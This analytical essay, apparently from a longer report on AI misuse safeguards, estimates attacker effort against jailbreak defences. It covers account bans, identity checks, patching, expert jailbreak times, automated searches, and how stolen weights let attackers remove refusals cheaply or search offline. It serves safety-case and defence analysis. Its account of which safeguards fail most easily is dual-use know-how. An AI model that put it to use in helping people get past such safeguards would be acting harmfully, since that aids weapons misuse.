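The 30 hours needed to overcome the bans prevent another 43 successes per 1,000 people. Halving the original 375 extra successes would require each of the six bans to take about 16 hours to overcome.

The result also depends heavily on people's patience. The example assumes that half of those still trying give up every 200 hours, so the full 70-hour delay reduces the number who succeed with the assistant's help by 22%. If half gave up every 50 hours, the same delay would reduce it by 62%. The developer would estimate patience by surveying experts, who have little data on how long such people persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with very uncertain inputs, but think it is usually better than no model.

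The number of requests matters much less if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because finding it accounts for most of *E*(*r*). OpenAI focuses on these jailbreaks in cybersecurity because serious attacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially with the number of exchanges, but this is true only if a failure forces the attacker to start again. With a 50% chance of success at each of 20 steps, an attacker who can retry each step needs an average of 40 tries, while one who has to restart needs an average of about a million attempts at the whole sequence.

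### Bans as a substitute for robust models

Bans play a much larger role in an earlier argument that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were fairly easy to jailbreak, as long as it checked identities, monitored queries and banned people promptly. An attacker may need hundreds of answers to make a biological weapon, but the provider only has to catch them once.

Suppose the monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, and the attacker needs 100 answers. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 without being caught. A monitor that misses most harmful queries would therefore still stop nearly every attacker who needs that many answers.

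This works only if a ban is final. An attacker who can return after each ban should expect about five bans over the 100 queries, which would add 25 hours at five hours per ban. The argument therefore depends mostly on identity checks, because without them the same monitor delays the attacker by only a few days.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. A prompt that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, so someone with a good jailbreak could have a far better chance than 0.6%. The protection is even weaker against an attacker who needs only ten answers, who has a 60% chance of getting them all before the monitor catches one. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to make for harms that take few requests.

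### How patching adds hours

Patching a jailbreak makes an attacker spend more hours, as well as more queries, on each answer. Clymer and colleagues suppose that a novice can use no more than three answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other parts of the project. A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find and lasts 20 days would then yield 60 answers, or one for every 40 minutes of searching. If the developer patches it after one day, it would yield only three answers, each taking more than 13 hours of searching.

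Because testers aren't building anything, they could use a new jailbreak on the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before a daily patch. To prevent this, the developer patches the test system every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variations of one that worked and give them to different testers to get more data on how well patching works.

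The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might pay. Buying a jailbreak wouldn't take it off the market, because the seller can sell the same text again, but it could expose the weakness before many people use it, so that the developer can patch it.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how well a patch can work against a known attack. Automated red-teaming found a universal jailbreak with a success rate of 83.0% on a set of cybersecurity tasks when blocking was switched off. The original safeguards reduced this to 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to zero.

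Those figures don't show how long an attacker would need to find a replacement, which determines the value of the patch. If adapting the old jailbreak took five hours instead of 40, daily patching would add less than two hours of work per answer. UK AISI repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6, each time after OpenAI had responded to the previous jailbreak, which suggests that experts with inside information can find replacements fairly quickly.

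### How many hours jailbreaks have taken

The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report has some of the best data on expert time. The institute's experts tested the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. They broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an already public jailbreak, while the newer model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

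| Comparison | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes and over 7 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | about 10 minutes and 5 hours |
| Recent models from two providers | about 30 minutes and 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | 6 hours |

Davies gave the middle two comparisons in his talk and attributed the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version.

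All these times are for experts. If a novice took ten times as long, seven hours would become 70, but nobody has published a reliable conversion from expert to novice times. The times also cover only the search for a jailbreak, whereas the safety case depends on how long it takes to fulfil a whole set of requests while the developer bans accounts and patches weaknesses.

A few hours of expert time can also involve many queries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model until it complied. Suppose a six-hour search sent 2,000 queries, the provider flagged 10% of them, and every tenth flag led to a ban. The attacker would lose 20 accounts. If regaining access took five hours per ban, the total would rise from six hours to 106.

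UK AISI cites 3,700 hours of red-teaming for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with one fully successful jailbreak. That total combines the time of everyone who took part, including those who failed, while AISI's own figures are the times of successful attacks by its experts. It therefore doesn't follow that the classifiers were 500 times harder to break than a model that took seven hours.

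One success is also too few to reliably estimate the average number of hours per universal jailbreak. Even if every hour of red-teaming had the same chance of success, the data would be consistent with an average from about 660 to 146,000 hours. In practice the chance varies enormously with skill, so a few strong participants could matter more than hundreds of weak ones. Clymer and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each participant, which would be more useful than the total.

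### Attackers the model leaves out

The uplift model covers only novices, and a better-funded attacker could treat bans as an expense instead of a delay. That distinction isn't clear even for novices, because at the illustrative price of $10 per account, someone with just under $30,000 could buy almost 3,000 accounts. A ban would then delay them for as long as the purchase took.

An expert may also need fewer answers from the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers both well-resourced attackers and small operations in cybersecurity, and OpenAI is preparing for models that could help an expert create a new pathogen. A safety case for such models would need to estimate effort and patience separately for those groups rather than rely on the result for novices, because a delay that makes a hobbyist give up may hardly matter to a paid team.

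### When attackers share a jailbreak

The model treats attempts as independent, but one person can find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. In the earlier example, sharing would save everyone except the finder the 40 hours of searching. It would also save them most of the 30 hours of bans, because using a working jailbreak triggers fewer flags than searching for one.

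Clymer and colleagues dealt with some of this by letting testers use jailbreaks they found online or bought, and by continuing the tests after the model was released. They also simulated what would happen if the safeguards suddenly collapsed after someone released a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. The developer had promised to fix such problems within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model.

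That three-month margin comes from example inputs and wouldn't apply to every kind of harm. If a project took three days once the attacker had a jailbreak, a one-month response would be too slow. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak first, and it may have little chance of noticing one that a small group keeps private.

### Automation and the meaning of an hour

Hours are a poor measure of effort when a program does the searching. If an attacker spends two hours setting up a search that runs for three days, the effort could be counted as two hours or 74. The uplift model should use the number that affects whether a novice gives up, which is probably closer to two if they can work on something else while the search runs.

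OpenAI instead reports how much computing time its automated red-teaming used. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For one part of Astra's testing, it estimates 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the target model's computing. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, the GPT-5.6 search would have cost $700,000, far more than a novice could pay. But these totals reflect how thoroughly OpenAI searched, not the minimum an attacker would need, and OpenAI's testers could see internal information that attackers can't.

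The ban test can remain just as important when attackers automate the search. Suppose regaining access takes five hours after each ban. If automation cut the search from 40 hours to five but increased the number of bans from six to 30, the total would rise from 70 hours to 155. The attacker would save time only if regaining access also became faster.

AI agents may eventually help attackers pass identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet, and its tasks include passing identity checks for financial services. The best models' success rate across 11 of these tasks rose from below 5% in early 2023 to above 60% by summer 2025. The tasks are simplified, and the overall rate doesn't show how well the models handled identity checks. Still, a developer that measured the cost of a ban in 2025 would have good reason to repeat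 the test now, even if its own checks hadn't changed.

### The illegal routes that testers can't try

The estimate of hours per ban relies most on expert judgement for illegal ways of regaining access, which are also the ones that matter most. A red team working within the law might need 20 hours to regain access, while a criminal might find a route that takes 30 minutes. Six bans would then add three hours instead of 120. Attackers will tend to use the easier route, so even a careful measurement of the legal one could be almost irrelevant.

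Experts can make cautious guesses, but a very cautious one would give bans almost no value. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative assessments can exaggerate the danger and burden companies unnecessarily. Developers would do better to publish a range for the illegal routes and show whether the safety case still holds at the low end. If it holds with 30 minutes of attacker effort per ban, the developer doesn't need to settle the exact figure.

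An estimate in hours can also be too low because it leaves out fear of punishment. Some novices might stop after one ban, even if they could return in ten minutes, because the developer knows who they are and could report them to the authorities. The uplift model cannot account for this deterrent because it assumes that the assistant and its safeguards affect risk only through the time an attempt takes.

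### Whether any developer has published a ban test

Published developer tests of account bans are hard to find. In its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts on bans to create "meaningful friction" for people seeking biological or chemical weapons. The cards describe how OpenAI reviews and restricts accounts, but neither reports how long a banned person takes to regain access.

OpenAI may have privately measured how many hours of work a ban adds for an attacker. Each system card summarises an internal safeguards report, which OpenAI withholds partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the methods secret, but publishing a typical number of hours would reveal much less. A very low number might encourage attackers, but in that case the developer should probably strengthen its identity checks before relying on bans in a safety case.

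## What a copy of the weights removes from the attacker's costs

Bans, identity checks and rate limits work only while the attacker's queries pass through the provider's computers. An attacker with the weights can run the whole search on private hardware, where the provider cannot see it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but copying those of a closed model requires theft or a dishonest insider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case of such copying as of December 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

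### The 660,000-query search on private hardware

If an attacker repeated UK AISI's search against Anthropic's safeguards on a private copy of everything the search involved, including the classifiers, 660,000 trials would take an hour and 50 minutes at an assumed 100 trials a second.

| Cost | Through the provider | On private hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for trials | about $330 in API fees | computing, perhaps $165 to $330 for a small model |
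| Time | 2.2 hours at 5,000 a minute, 9.2 days at 50 | 1.8 hours at 100 a second |
| Flags, if half the trials draw one | 330,000 | none |
| Accounts, if ten flags bring a ban | 33,000 | none |
| Feedback from a failed trial | blocked or not blocked | scores, probabilities and internal activity |
| Patches | can end the search or spoil its result | never reach the copy |
| Labour | months to develop the method | much the same, plus setting up the hardware |

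The attacker saves very little time, because 100 trials a second is 6,000 a minute, only slightly more than OpenAI's lowest standard tier allows. The attacker's speed is limited by hardware instead of a rate limit, and an attacker with one chip could easily be slower than a paying customer.

The assumed speed is also optimistic for a small operation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran jailbreak attacks on small open-weight models with a single mid-range data-centre chip. Their faster attacks took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours for 200 requests with up to ten queries each, or roughly one query a second at best. At that speed, 660,000 trials would take at least 165 to 330 GPU-hours, and finishing in an hour and 50 minutes would require at least 90 chips. A search that needed only a classifier's verdict would run faster, because in these attacks the model wrote an answer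 to each query and a judge then evaluated it.

At the illustrative $1 per GPU-hour used earlier, the computing would cost $165 to $330, about the same as the API fees. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model 50 times as large might cost $8,000 to $16,500. A provider spreads its hardware over many customers and keeps it busy, so an attacker could well pay more per trial running the model themselves than using the API.

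Nearly all of the saving comes from no longer having queries flagged. With a copy of the weights, the term for flagged queries in Debenedetti and colleagues' cost formula falls to zero. At $10 per account, that term came to $330,000 in the example, far more than the computing would cost even for the larger model.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who queries a live model usually sees an answer, a refusal or a block. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks that adapt to defences, defines full access as knowing the model's design and parameters, observing its internal states, and computing gradients. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output. An attacker with a copy of a safeguard classifier could see that changing a prompt lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.98, while a live system would block both versions.

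Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed about a tenth as many queries when they could see token probabilities, so richer feedback can greatly shorten a search. But a well-designed search can beat a poor one that has more information. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) reports that, on one open model, a search that used token probabilities but not gradients outperformed the original gradient-based attack by about 30%.

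### Measuring attacks in computation

Once the provider is out of the picture, counting queries makes less sense, because one trial may take thousands of times as much computing as another. Researchers instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Processing text takes about this many:

*operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens*

Computing gradients adds about twice that amount. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) used this kind of total, including the work of any attacker or judge model, as its main measure of attack effort. It also noted that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as taking no effort, because the total leaves out the work of finding them.

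Ehghaghi and colleagues applied the measure to ten open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used the 200 HarmBench requests and the 100 JailbreakBench requests, allowed up to ten queries per request, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They compared three attacks: a set of hand-written templates, PAIR, and GCG, which needs the weights because it uses gradients. They mainly report the average computation per request at the point where an attack has succeeded on half the requests, which the table gives for HarmBench in trillions of operations.

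| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached half |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

GCG, the attack that needs the weights, took the most computation on every model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it took about ten times as much as PAIR and nearly 18 times as much as the templates. It also succeeded less often within ten steps, on 73% of requests, compared with 97% for PAIR and 94% for the templates. A thief could therefore do better by running an ordinary black-box attack on the stolen copy than by using the gradients. The comparison is a little unfair to GCG, which normally runs for hundreds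 of steps. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also found that rewriting prompts was more efficient than optimisation, with gains that levelled off as the attacker used more computation.

The study counts ten queries for GCG, but each GCG step tests 128 candidate prompts on the model before choosing one. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run these tests on private hardware. Sending every candidate to a provider instead would take about 1,280 queries.

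All these attacks cost very little money. If PAIR's run on the 7-billion-parameter model took a full GPU-hour at $1, its 194 successes cost about half a cent each. If GCG's run took ten hours at the same price, the longest time that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, its 146 successes cost about 7 cents each.

Judging the answers seems to account for much of the total. By the formula, the smallest model needs only about 0.25 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer, so most of the 8.2 trillion in the templates column must come from the judge. The judge adds the same amount of computation whatever the target model's size, which makes the template attack look less sensitive to model size than it is. The exact totals are also uncertain. The paper gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, which would take its 8-billion-parameter judge 32 trillion operations, more than several of the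 totals in the table. The 2,000 may be characters, which would make the figures roughly consistent. If it is tokens, the totals are too low.

In the two Qwen3 rows, extra safety training made PAIR's attack more expensive and cut its success rate from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's prompts. Tests through an API can therefore make a model look safer than it would be after someone stole it.

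### Operations or queries

Ehghaghi et al. argue that developers should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, and that the number of operations is the best common measure of that expense because it converts into GPU-hours, energy or dollars. He et al. object that two attacks with the same number of operations can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider. Menon and Cheng likewise distinguish calls to the protected system from work done elsewhere.

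Both sides seem right, but about different attackers. Counting operations suits an attacker searching on private hardware, where only computation limits the number of trials. Counting queries suits an attacker working against a live system, because flagged prompts can lead to a ban and offline computation carries no such risk.

At these prices, the need for computation alone also does little to deter attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes defences that are as hard to break as cryptography from those that take only, say, a few days of GPU time to break. Running one chip for three days at $1 an hour costs $72.

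### Attackers who only want the answers

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists model replication and targeted attacks among the dangers of stolen weights. The two require very different amounts of further work.

An attacker with a copy of the weights can get harmful answers from it without going through the provider again. They may not need a jailbreak either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are built into the weights, and that a thief could remove them and share an unrestricted version. A jailbreak prompt, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour only temporarily. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) calls a model with its safeguards disabled an "evil twin", as capable as the original.

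Removing the refusals is cheap. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending against this, reports that its own test attacks took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours, or under $2 at the illustrative price. Training a comparable harmful model from one without safety training would take 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. For a larger model, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Those figures come from older or smaller models, and removing the refusals from a current flagship would cost more.

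The separate classifiers don't protect a stolen model, because the thief has no reason to run them. An attacker with the weights therefore avoids the 660,000 queries needed to get past Anthropic's classifiers. NTIA's *public safety*, a US government page on openly available weights, makes the wider point that safeguards on an API don't reliably carry over to a model people can download.

The attacker still has to pay to run the model. A large model needs several expensive chips for as long as the attacker keeps querying it, while an API customer pays only for the queries. The attacker also has to be able to tell whether the answers are right, and having the weights doesn't help with that.

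### Attackers who still need the live system

Other attackers need the provider's own system to misbehave. They may want to hijack an AI agent with access to a company's files, or their copy may be of an older model than the one they are targeting. They can prepare the attack in private, but they eventually have to send it to the live system, which brings back several costs.

A provider may store its classifiers separately from the main model, so an attacker who steals the model may not get them. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that adding classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, so a copy of the main model alone leaves out the part that stops most attacks. The search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* used its 660,000 queries on the classifiers, so stealing only the main model would have saved the researchers almost none of them. In Anthropic's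 newer system, the first check uses the main model's internal activations. A thief could reproduce those activations but would still lack the small classifier trained to read them.

A stolen copy of the weights doesn't include patches made after the theft. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on an automated attacker, reports that its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. Someone who practised on an earlier model would probably overestimate their chances against the current one.

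The live model may also differ from the copy because it has had further training or receives instructions the attacker can't see. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared GCG attacks on one small model and sent them to another, where the attacks succeeded on only 15% of requests. More computation on the first model didn't raise that figure. The paper names different source models in its set-up and its results, so it is unclear how closely the source and target were related. In a prompt-injection test, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that an attack prepared on a closely related model worked 63.9% of the time, while those prepared on other model families never worked. Attacks prepared on an exact copy should work more often still, but only against the parts of the system that were copied.

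An attacker with a copy of the weights still has to try the finished prompt on the live model at least once, and probably adjust it. In tests on models that read images, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) got its highest success rates by adding 121 live queries per image to an attack that could otherwise be prepared without any. If a jailbreaker needed only 20 live queries, the provider flagged half of them, and ten flags led to a ban, the jailbreaker would lose one account.

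### How much the copy saves

No public study seems to have measured how many live queries an attacker saves by having a language model's weights. The closest figure is for image classifiers. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) prepared an attack on a substitute model and used it as the starting point for a black-box search. This cut the average number of queries by 78%, from 10,522 to 2,350, and half the attacks succeeded within 12 queries.

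The same percentage would leave about 147,000 queries in the 660,000-query search. If half were flagged and the provider banned each account after ten flags, the attacker would still lose about 7,400 accounts, or $74,000 at $10 each. With exact copies of both the model and its classifiers, the attacker might need only 20 queries and one account. The difference depends mostly on whether the attacker has the classifiers, so a provider has good reason to guard them as carefully as its main model, even though they can't answer users' questions.

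A copy of the weights saves little on the cheaper attacks. FAR.AI's average cost for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 was $58, so free computing would save $58 plus the price of any lost accounts. An attack that works within 20 queries needs only one account. Savings this small wouldn't justify stealing a model, and renting hardware large enough to run it might cost more than the jailbreak.

The saving also has to cover the cost of getting the copy. An open-weight model costs almost nothing to get, and NTIA warns that experiments on such models can reveal ways to attack proprietary ones. Stealing a closed model from a well-guarded company would probably cost far more than $330,000, so saving on accounts is a poor reason to try. A thief would more likely want the model itself, with the cheaper search as a by-product.
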